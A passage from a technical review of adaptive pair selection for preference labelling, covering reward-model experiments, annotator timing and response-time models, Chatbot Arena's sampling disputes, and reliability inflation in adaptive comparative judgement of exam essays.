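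Later work on simulated robots gave mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing pairs by disagreement improved performance on some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. Shin and colleagues found that disagreement within an ensemble worked better than the other selection methods they tried. They also found that many standard benchmarks are unsuitable for comparing selection methods. When they replaced every reward in the training data with zero or another constant, the policies often did as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better. Performance on those benchmarks therefore can't show whether one set of labels was better than another.

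### Human comparisons of Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving tested active selection on an existing dataset of 92,858 human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when a selection method chose that pair.

The reward model had 417 million parameters and came from a small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Each method collected 4,096 labels. For each label, it received 16 random candidate pairs and picked one. The baseline picked at random, and the three active rules were:

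- **Uncertainty sampling:** pick the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%.
- **Thompson sampling:** pick one member of the ensemble at random, then the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward.
- **Variance:** pick the pair on which the members' predictions differ most, much as in the 2017 method.

Over five random seeds, none of the active rules was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

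The experiment could easily have missed a modest saving, though. After training on the whole dataset, a reward model of this size predicted people's choices correctly only 61.8% of the time, with a margin of error of three points. The full dataset is four and a half doublings of 4,096 labels, so even if accuracy at 4,096 labels was no better than chance, it rose by at most 2.6 points per doubling on average. A rule that saved a third of the labels would make 4,096 chosen labels as useful as about 6,100 random ones, which might raise accuracy by a point or so. A tenfold saving would have been much easier to detect.

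### Why disagreement was a poor guide

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it kept choosing pairs of summaries that split people evenly. The variance rule should avoid such pairs.

To find out why the variance rule also failed, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated annotator. This gave them the exact probability of each answer. They could then check whether the ensemble disagreed most on the pairs where its predictions were furthest from those probabilities.

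Disagreement was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 models, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the models were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer, and was then trained on a random half of the labels. Copies of one model can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. In Gleave and Irving's view, starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed but makes it harder to estimate uncertainty with an ensemble.

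They didn't test this by building an ensemble from separately pretrained models, so it remains a conjecture. They also suggested that random selection may simply be strong on a narrow task like summarisation. They thought that thousands of models might be enough, since the correlation rose with the size of the ensemble. The uncertainty network that Asghari and colleagues later used online provides a large ensemble with less compute.

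### Adding variety among the prompts

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called BAL-PM on the same Reddit dataset. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well.

They kept a language model with 7 billion parameters unchanged and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. They first chose pairs by expected information gain alone, as ASAP does for a fixed list. With this ensemble, that means choosing pairs on which the networks disagree, as the variance rule does. On the Reddit data, this did no better than random selection.

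Melo and colleagues trace this failure to redundant pairs within each batch. BAL-PM therefore adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{score} = \text{model uncertainty} + \beta \times \text{novelty of the prompt}$$

Novelty is high when few of the prompts already selected have similar features, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Suppose the three most uncertain pairs all contain summaries of one post about a landlord. A rule based on uncertainty alone would put all three in the batch. After BAL-PM picks one, the novelty of the other two falls, so it may next pick a slightly less uncertain pair about another subject instead. BAL-PM updates novelty after each pick, but uncertainty only after people have labelled the whole batch.

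The Reddit pool contains many such repeats because its pairs cover only about 14,000 different posts. About 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct with expected information gain alone, compared with nearly all of them with BAL-PM for most of the training.

BAL-PM still saved labels with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, needing 31% to 33% fewer than random selection. Expected information gain alone still gave no benefit, so the failure of selection by disagreement on this dataset is not limited to small models.

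Melo and colleagues also report needing 68% fewer labels when they tested the model on news summaries. The labels still came from the Reddit pool, and the news comparisons were used only to measure how well the model's predictions carried over to another kind of text, so someone collecting labels on news summaries shouldn't assume the same saving. The result suggests that a varied set of prompts helps a reward model on unfamiliar text, which fits the theoretical case for coverage.

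Part of the 33% saving may come from avoiding repeated posts. Drawing 14,000 random pairs from this pool will cover only about two thirds of the posts. A collector with plenty of fresh prompts can avoid these repeats without any selection rule by labelling one pair per prompt. The novelty term doesn't use the labels, so that part of the method is designed selection, although Melo and colleagues found that both terms contributed.

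Redundancy is a less likely explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because they drew a new random set of 16 candidates for every label. They measured success by counting correct predictions, while Melo and colleagues used log-likelihood, which also rewards more accurate probabilities and can therefore detect smaller improvements. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it's unknown whether the saving would carry over to one.

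### Gains that disappeared with human labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active selection with both synthetic and human labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They used 12 datasets of simulated robot movements and small reward models with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each method started with eight labels and chose 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000. The synthetic labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and roughly 5% to 15% of them favoured the worse movement.

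They compared five ways of estimating model uncertainty, each with random pairs and with pairs chosen by expected information gain. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in 200 combinations of the network's weights instead of in every weight separately. It updates them after each label with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for revising an estimate as new measurements arrive. The table gives the gain from active selection with synthetic labels, measured by the average log-likelihood over the whole run:

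| How the method estimates uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Curvature around a single fitted network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampled weights in the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The five separately trained networks gained the most. They started from different random weights, so their gain fits the view that an ensemble needs members that aren't too alike. But PreferenceEKF with random pairs scored about 0.04 higher than those networks did with active selection. As in the comparison of DPO with SimPO, changing the training method helped more than changing the pairs.

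Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with an existing collection of crowd-sourced human labels. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random pairs, and none predicted the labels well.

They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, while all the methods assume that everyone has the same ones. They didn't try using labels from just one annotator, so individuals could equally have answered inconsistently. If 30% of the human labels were wrong, against 10% of the synthetic ones, then by the $1/(1-2q)^2$ rule for random errors, 60 human labels would be worth only about 15 synthetic ones. That may be too few for a method to learn which pairs to select.

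Whatever the cause, the five separately trained networks also lost their advantage. Making the members of an ensemble less alike may be necessary for active selection to work with human labels, but it wasn't enough here.

### The limits of replayed labels

All these comparisons on human data reuse existing labels, which is much cheaper than collecting new ones. Gleave and Irving tested four methods over five seeds, which would have required about 82,000 labels if they had collected new ones.

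But a replay is limited to pairs that people have already labelled. The Reddit dataset has about seven pairs per post, while sixteen new outputs to one prompt would give 120. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that new pairs might be more informative than any in the dataset, so their test may understate the benefit of active selection. The advantage of any selection rule must also shrink as the pool runs out, because all methods have the same data once they have selected every pair.

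A replay also cannot follow a policy that changes during training, because nobody has labelled its new outputs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) generated new outputs from the policy in every round. To avoid paying for human labels each time, it used a reward model trained on existing human choices to label them. This allows online collection, but the annotator is again simulated.

Annotators' behaviour could bias a replay in the other direction. The people who labelled the Reddit summaries were not using an adaptive scheme. If such a scheme had sent them mostly disputed pairs, they might have answered more slowly or less carefully. A replay returns their original answers however many difficult pairs come first, so it may overstate the saving.

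To resolve this, an experiment would have to collect fresh human labels under both random and adaptive selection, then train a reward model or policy on each set. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The recent large comparisons used models as annotators, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives cost and reproducibility as the reasons. The 2015 experiments by Shah and colleagues used paid workers but did not test adaptive pairing or preferences.

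## Annotators' time, errors and waiting

Collecting fewer labels saves less time if each label takes longer. Suppose adaptive pairing needs a fraction $f$ of the labels that random pairing needs, and each one takes $k$ times as long. It then takes $fk$ times as many annotator hours, so it saves time only if $fk$ is below 1.

BAL-PM's saving of a third disappears at $k = 1.5$, and the saving of half in Maystre and Grossglauser's simulation disappears at $k = 2$. A tenfold saving would outweigh almost any realistic slowdown.

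The same reasoning applies to single pairs. A label on an even pair carries Fisher information of 0.25 about the reward gap, and a label on a pair with a gap of 2 carries 0.105. The even pair therefore gives more information per second unless it takes at least about 2.4 times as long to label. Compared with a pair with a gap of 1, the limit is 1.27 times as long.

### How long a label takes

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators who compared chatbot outputs from Anthropic's HH dataset, in conversations of three to five turns. Over 4,200 judgements, the annotators averaged 56 seconds each for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds.

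Longer texts take much more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. Each preference label took 419 seconds on average, excluding extreme times. At these speeds, 10,000 labels take about 160 hours for the HH conversations and 1,160 hours for the long answers. Using a third fewer labels would save about 53 and 388 hours respectively, provided adaptively selected pairs took no longer to label than random ones.

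Annotators spend some of their time on comparisons that yield no preference. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators could answer "neutral", and did so in 31% of the helpfulness judgements and 44% of the harmlessness judgements. If neutral answers take as long as the others and a developer discards them, each usable label requires about 83 seconds of annotation for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. A rule that selects close pairs would probably lead to even more neutral answers.

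A collector can also try to learn more from each pair an annotator reads. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose the better answer, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. The marking and ticking raised the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new training pair with the improved version preferred.

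A policy trained on these rewards reached an Elo rating of 1,634 in human comparisons, against 1,465 for one trained on the ordinary labels, which corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, when reading takes most of the time, asking annotators more about a pair may be a cheaper way to improve results than choosing a different pair.

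### Whether close pairs take longer

Psychologists often describe quick choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster towards one side. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, the model therefore predicts faster answers when the options differ more in utility.

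*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version of the model in which the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Its equations imply that a pair with reward gap $g$ takes, on average, this fraction of the decision time of an even pair:

$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{g/2}$$

The predicted slowdown is smaller than the one that would cancel the even pair's advantage:

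| Compared with a pair whose gap is | Even pair's predicted decision time | Decision time at which its advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 times as long | 1.27 times |
| 2 | 1.31 times as long | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 2.07 times as long | 14 times |

Close pairs are therefore still the better choice for measuring gaps, but they save a smaller share of decision time than of labels. On a list whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1.15, choosing only evenly matched pairs could save at most 32% of the labels and, if the model is right, at most about 21% of the decision time. With a standard deviation of 2, the limits rise to 52% of the labels and about 35% of the decision time.

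Reading time reduces the effect of the gap on total time. If reading takes 40 seconds and deciding takes 17 on an even pair, the model predicts a total of 57 seconds for that pair and 53 for a pair with a gap of 2, so the even pair takes 8% longer. But the model treats reading as a fixed delay before the decision, while someone comparing two similar essays may go back and reread both. No published study appears to have timed close and lopsided pairs of chatbot outputs separately, so the real value of $k$ is unknown.

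There are measurements from labelling tasks of another kind. Varadarajan, Juhng and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection*, asked annotators whether two thoughts in a tweet contradicted each other. The natural rate of contradictions was about 4%. They timed 125 examples from each of five selection methods:

| Selection method | Seconds per label | Share of contradictions |
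|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.96 | 3.2% |
| Most uncertain prediction (entropy) | 12.78 | 6.8% |
| Most representative of the pool (CoreSet) | 11.89 | 6.0% |
| Similar examples with conflicting predictions (CAL) | 11.88 | 4.8% |
| Highest predicted chance of a contradiction | 13.55 | 7.6% |

The most uncertain examples took annotators 7% longer than random ones, and the likely contradictions took 13% longer. The other two active methods took no extra time. A 13% slowdown cancels out a saving of about 12% in labels, so it would matter mainly when the saving is modest. In this study, the slowest method still found contradictions in less than half the time, at 178 seconds each against 374 for random selection, although these rates come from only a handful of contradictions.

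Varadarajan and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Settles, Craven and Friedland, *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, as evidence that actively chosen examples take longer to label than random ones. Neither study asked people which of two outputs they preferred.

### Guesses, confusion and agreement

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators agree 96% of the time on a pair with a gap of 4, 79% at a gap of 2, 61% at a gap of 1 and 50% on an even pair. A rule that favours close pairs will therefore make even careful annotators look unreliable. A collector who dismisses annotators for disagreeing too often would have to allow for how close their pairs were.

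Some mistakes have nothing to do with closeness. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of answers are random guesses. The chance that an annotator chooses A becomes $P = \epsilon/2 + (1-\epsilon)p$, and the information in one label becomes

$$\frac{\left[(1-\epsilon)\,p(1-p)\right]^2}{P(1-P)}$$

If a tenth of the answers are guesses, an evenly matched pair loses 19% of its information and a pair with a gap of 2 loses 36%. The lopsided pair loses more because most of its information comes from rare surprising answers, and guesses produce surprising answers too. One label on the even pair then gives as much information as three labels on the lopsided pair, compared with 2.4 without guessing. Careless answers alone therefore don't justify giving annotators easier pairs.

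Guesses also bias an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which doesn't allow for them. If annotators guess a tenth of their answers, the fit still estimates a gap of 0 correctly, but it estimates a gap of 2 as about 1.7 and a gap of 4 as about 2.6, however many labels the collector buys.

Random clicking has the opposite effect if it happens only on close pairs. Suppose people sometimes click at random when they can't tell two outputs apart, but never do so on pairs with a gap of 2. Pairs with a gap of 2 become more informative than even pairs once random clicks make up more than about 35% of the answers on even pairs. Because close pairs take longer to judge, the threshold is lower per unit of time, at about 26% if an even pair takes 1.31 times as long as a pair with a gap of 2.

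Nobody seems to have measured that share for chatbot outputs. We can't work it out from the test-retest and agreement rates described earlier, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts inconsistent answers on close pairs.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs that are hard for the model to predict but easy for the person to judge. Their baseline was volume removal, a popular rule in robotics that tries to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. In practice, it chooses pairs for which the candidates' average prediction is closest to 50%.

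In one example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal selects 4.9 and 5.1 for the owner to compare, which divides the range in half, but the owner can't tell these speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to two identical movements, from which the robot would learn nothing.

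Their alternative is to maximise the expected information gain, as ASAP does for a fixed list. They write it as

$$\text{the model's uncertainty about the answer} - \text{the person's average uncertainty}$$

The second term measures label noise. Suppose the owner's reward falls by one unit for every metre per second away from the preferred speed, and all preferred speeds from 0 to 10 are equally likely. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits, because even an owner whose preferred speed is 2 would choose 4.9 only 55% of the time. A choice between 2 and 8 also tests whether the preferred speed is above or below 5, but its expected gain is about 0.76 bits because most owners can answer confidently.

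At the start, the robot has no data on which speed the owner would prefer, so a label on a pair with a large gap in an unknown direction is very informative. Once the direction is clear, another label on the same pair adds little, and information gain is higher for closer pairs. This is consistent with the calculation in which even pairs carry the most information, because Fisher information measures how well a label refines an estimate that is already close to the truth.

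Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated robot tasks with 100 simulated users. Using it, they learned the users' reward functions faster than with volume removal. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random pairs. They then tested it with 15 people on two of the simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, mixed together so that they couldn't tell which rule had chosen a question.

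People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the movement the robot learned from those questions. This is direct evidence from people that easier questions can teach a model more. But the study compared these questions with another active rule's, so it doesn't show a saving over random pairing. It also recorded ratings of ease instead of answer times. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses the same selection rule and adds human demonstrations.

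The method can also subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and stop when no remaining question has a positive net value. Suppose a collector sets the penalty at 0.005 bits per second of annotator time. A pair that offers 0.35 bits and takes 57 seconds has a net value of 0.065 bits. A pair that offers 0.45 bits but takes 80 seconds has a net value of 0.05 bits, so the rule selects the first pair. Bıyık and colleagues suggest answer time as one possible basis for the penalty, but their main test of stopping used a measure of how easy a question was to interpret.

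### Learning from response times

If people answer faster when their preference is strong, the time itself is a second piece of information. In the diffusion model, the strength of a preference is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

where a choice counts as 1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose one person chooses A in all 20 comparisons on each of two pairs, taking 2 seconds on the first pair and 4 on the second. Choices alone can't show which preference is stronger, since no finite gap fits either pair best. With the times, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.25, so the first preference is twice as strong. To combine different pairs, the method fits feature weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

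Decision times help most on lopsided pairs, where the choice is almost certain and carries little information. If the person's decision threshold is known, the model implies that a choice and its time together carry information in proportion to the average decision time. Each second of deciding then yields the same information on average, whatever the gap. Close pairs keep an advantage only because the annotator has to read each new pair, and the longer decisions on close pairs yield more information per reading.

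*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* ran simulations in which the budget was measured in time instead of labels. It fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times. The task was to find the participant's favourite option before time ran out. When pairs were selected in the same way, using choices and response times together gave fewer errors than using choices alone. A design that favoured close pairs and used only choices made the most errors.

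That design had done better in an earlier simulation, where it was given the true preferences and every pair used the same share of the budget. With a time budget, it had to estimate which pairs were close, and those pairs took longer to answer. The reversal shows that budgeting by labels instead of time can favour the wrong method. However, the simulated participants followed the diffusion model, so the result doesn't test whether people take longer over close pairs of texts.

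The method also needs reliable response times. Its developers warn that crowd workers' attention varies, and a worker who stops to answer the door would appear to have a weak preference. With chatbot outputs, a long response time may mean only that the text took longer to read. A later paper, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), builds on the same diffusion model, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when the times are ignored.

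He and colleagues got a less encouraging result with raw interface records, which included timestamps, clicks and scrolling. They had language models predict a person's next judgements from examples of that person's past ones. Adding the interface records lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% on helpfulness. They suggest that simple summaries, such as the total time spent on each output, might work better than a long list of events.

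### What rounds cost

A collector who uses random pairing can prepare every pair in advance and hand them to any number of annotators, whereas one who uses adaptive pairing has to wait for answers before choosing more pairs. If 50 annotators each take 57 seconds per label, they finish 10,000 random pairs in about 3.2 hours. An adaptive scheme that needs a third fewer labels of the same length takes about 2.1 hours of labelling. If retraining and choosing new pairs takes half an hour between rounds, two such breaks use up nearly all the time saved.

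The scheme still saves about 53 hours of work if the annotators can do something else during the breaks. If the collector pays all 50 annotators to wait, each break adds 25 paid hours, so two breaks cancel nearly all of the saving. A developer short of money may therefore prefer adaptive pairing in cases where a developer short of time would not.

Waiting is worse with rules that choose one pair at a time, because only one person can work at once. *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) reduced the waiting by issuing many pairs together. The method ranks a fixed list, such as different versions of a video. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the labels so far and calculates the expected information gain of every pair. It then builds a spanning tree, which links all $N$ items with $N-1$ pairs, as each of ASAP's batches does.

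Suppose four items have these expected gains:

| Pair | A–B | A–C | B–C | C–D | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Among items A, B, C and D, the three most informative pairs are A–B, A–C and B–C, but they leave out D. Hybrid-MST weights each pair by one divided by its information gain and finds the tree that connects all four items with the smallest total weight. This tree consists of A–B, A–C and C–D, which three annotators can label at the same time.

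Li and colleagues calculated how long a batch of $N-1$ comparisons would take if viewing a pair and answering took 15 seconds. Crowd-BT and Hodge-active are earlier adaptive methods that choose pairs one at a time:

| Items | Crowd-BT | Hodge-active | Hybrid-MST, everyone working at once | Hybrid-MST, one person after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 135.8 s | 135.0 s | 15.1 s | 135.1 s |
| 20 | 288.6 s | 285.0 s | 15.2 s | 285.2 s |
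| 100 | 1,782.0 s | 1,485.1 s | 17.9 s | 1,487.9 s |

With 100 items and 99 annotators, the batch takes about 18 seconds instead of 25 minutes. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work, because 99 people still spend 15 seconds each. Random pairs could be labeled in parallel just as quickly, without the extra 3 seconds of computation.

The ideal case also assumes that all annotators finish at the same time. Harmlessness judgements in *PERSONAJUDGE* took a median of 48 seconds and an average of 56, so some took much longer than most. If such times follow a lognormal distribution, which is a common skewed curve, the slowest of 99 annotators would typically need a little over three minutes. The others would be idle for most of that time unless they had more pairs waiting.

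Hybrid-MST picks the single most informative pair each time until the number of labels reaches the number of possible pairs, and only then switches to trees. For 100 items, this first phase has 4,950 comparisons and would take about 25 hours at 18 seconds each. The next 4,950 could take as little as 15 minutes with trees and 99 annotators working in parallel. To save time, a collector could instead have every pair labelled once in parallel at the start, but would lose the benefit of adaptive pairing in that phase.

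In simulations with between 10% and 40% of votes reversed, Li and colleagues found that picking the single best pair was generally more accurate in the first phase. After that, using trees to pick pairs in batches was more accurate, especially when errors were common.

In another simulation, with 60 items and a tenth of votes reversed, Hybrid-MST needed about a quarter as many labels as comparing all pairs equally often to reach the same accuracy. At 15 seconds per label, this cuts the work from about 111 hours to 28. The true scores spanned roughly 12 units on the logistic scale, which is wide compared with the noise and favours adaptive pairing. Even without reversed votes, choosing close pairs on such a list could save at most about 70% of the labels. Reversed votes reduce the information from lopsided pairs more than from close ones.

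Li and colleagues also replayed human comparisons of distorted videos, from 209 annotators, and of distorted images, from 328. Hybrid-MST estimated the scores more accurately than the two one-at-a-time methods, though Hodge-active was slightly better at ranking when there were few labels. The simulation of 60 items and the replays counted every label as taking the same time, so the saving in hours depends on close pairs of images or videos taking no longer to judge than random ones.

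## Adaptive pairing in use: chatbot rankings, exam marking and batch collection

Unlike an experiment that ends when its labels run out, an organisation that collects preferences for years has to keep its annotators interested, defend its results to the people it ranks, and reuse the data for purposes it didn't plan for. Organisations that rank chatbots or mark exams have used adaptive pairing under these conditions, and some in each field have since moved back towards random pairing.

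### The sampling rule for Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The platform decides which two models answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing each pair of models with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}}$$

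where $n$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance. The first term is the standard error of the pair's win rate and the second is what the standard error would be after one more vote, so the rule favours pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single vote, $p(1-p)$, the rule works out like this:

| Votes so far | Win rate of the stronger model | Chance of selection, relative to the first row |
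|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 400 | 90% | 0.08 |

A pair's chance of being selected depends much more on how many votes it already has than on how evenly matched it is. In the long run, a pair with a 90% win rate would still get about four-fifths as many votes as an even pair.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation, drawing synthetic votes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 213,576 votes from the site. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the adaptive rule, or 35% fewer. Estimating the models' scores to a given precision took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the adaptive rule, only 5% fewer.

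The difference probably comes from how the votes are spread. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so 6,800 random votes average fewer than six per pair, and some pairs get only one or two by chance. The adaptive rule gives these pairs more votes, which helps when estimating a separate win rate for every pair. This matters much less for a model's score, which depends on its votes against all opponents.

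The 5% saving is more relevant because the leaderboard ranks models by score. It amounts to 800 votes, less than a day's worth when the site was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

### The dispute over sampling rates

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the platform's actual sampling was very different from this rule. Some of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones.

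They collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and calculated the share of each day's comparisons that included each model. The highest daily share for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. If the site had drawn uniformly from about 40 active models, each would have appeared in roughly 5% of comparisons.

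These are peak rates, and the highest of many daily figures probably overstates a model's usual share, because the sample averages only about 65 comparisons a day. But if a tenfold difference in votes lasted, the model with fewer votes would have a confidence interval about three times as wide as the other's.

The votes and prompts are also useful as training data, so unequal sampling gives some developers more of it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

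In its reply, Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience, and said that the largest laboratories often have several of the best models. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

Another disagreement was partly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the critics had put it at 8.8%. The critics' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with published weights that are not fully open-source. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

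Showing the leaders more often has some statistical justification, because the models at the top are often close together and separating them takes the most votes. But the platform's stated reason was the user experience. Its annotators are unpaid visitors who can leave, and many of them come to use good models. A company that pays its annotators doesn't need to attract them with good models.

### From uncertainty to near-uniform sampling

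Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site was using the 2024 rule and recommended a return to it. The platform has since adopted other rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, made the chance "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more comparisons for new or leading models. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default and allows adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. None of the three versions gives the probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how large the adjustments are.

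According to all three policies, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the platform samples pairs. In a reweighted fit, a vote on a pair that appears half as often as another counts twice as much. This makes the scores approximate what equal sampling would have produced. The weights are needed because a chatbot may do better against some opponents than its score predicts, so its score depends on which opponents it meets. They wouldn't be needed if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, because any connected set of pairs would lead to the same scores.

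This correction reduces precision. If half the pairs get 80% of the votes and the other half get 20%, then by the usual formula for weighted averages, 10,000 votes give about the same precision as 6,400 evenly spread ones. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records this effect in July 2025, when a new weighting scheme widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking. A sampling rule that concentrates votes can therefore lose much of its advantage when the platform reweights those votes for an overall ranking.

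Reweighting also cannot make up for votes that were never collected. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task to show how removing models while the prompts change can distort a ranking. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D was removed before the second task became common, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so B was ranked too high and D too low. The example is deliberately extreme, but no weighting of the existing votes could have corrected the ranking.

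Arena has also found a way to collect more votes without adaptive pairing. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and it began counting these votes in May. The votes showed new biases towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. Because it draws the models at random, it can separate these biases from model quality more easily than if it had matched models by score.

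### Adaptive pairing in exam marking

Schools and exam boards use paired comparisons to assess work that is hard to mark against a fixed scheme. In comparative judgement, judges read two pupils' essays and choose the better one, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns the choices into scores. In the adaptive version, the software pairs essays with similar current scores, much as a Swiss tournament pairs players.

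Early results looked excellent. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges. The usual measure is scale separation reliability:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the estimated scores} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}$$

The reliability coefficient estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the essays. A value of 0.97 means that 3% of the spread is error, provided the standard errors are right. Ordinary standard errors don't account for how an adaptive scheme chooses the next pairs using earlier results, which are partly due to chance.

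Suppose that all the essays are equally good, so every judgement is in effect a coin toss. Each essay first has ten random comparisons, and the organiser then divides the essays into a top half and a bottom half by number of wins. By luck alone, the top half will have won about 62% of its comparisons overall and 73% of those against the bottom half. A Bradley-Terry fit interprets this as a gap of about 1.0 between the halves. Each essay then has 40 more comparisons:

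| Opponents in the next 40 comparisons | Final gap between the halves | Reliability statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.2 | about 0 |
| From the same half only | about 1.0 | about 0.75 |

The correct reliability is zero in both cases. With random opponents, the lucky essays win only half of their later comparisons against the unlucky ones, and the false gap shrinks. With opponents from the same half, lucky essays meet only other lucky essays. They still win half the time, but that is consistent with a high rating when the opponents are also rated highly, so the gap remains. As comparisons accumulate, the standard errors keep falling, and the reliability statistic rises as if the gap were real.

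Tom Bramley, a researcher at the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation in 2015 that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate reliability. He and Chris Wheadon of No More Marking, a company that provides comparative judgement, also raised the problem at a conference that year, in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*.

Bramley and Vitello then tested the effect with real examiners in a study published in 2019. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the design, which used 150 English essays of about 500 words each from an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs. For a subset of the essays, Bramley and Vitello also collected judgements on every possible pair, which let them measure how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale.

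*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) likewise concludes that adaptive and Swiss schemes can greatly increase the bias in estimated scores. Current penalty methods don't solve the problem because they don't account for how these schemes generate the data.

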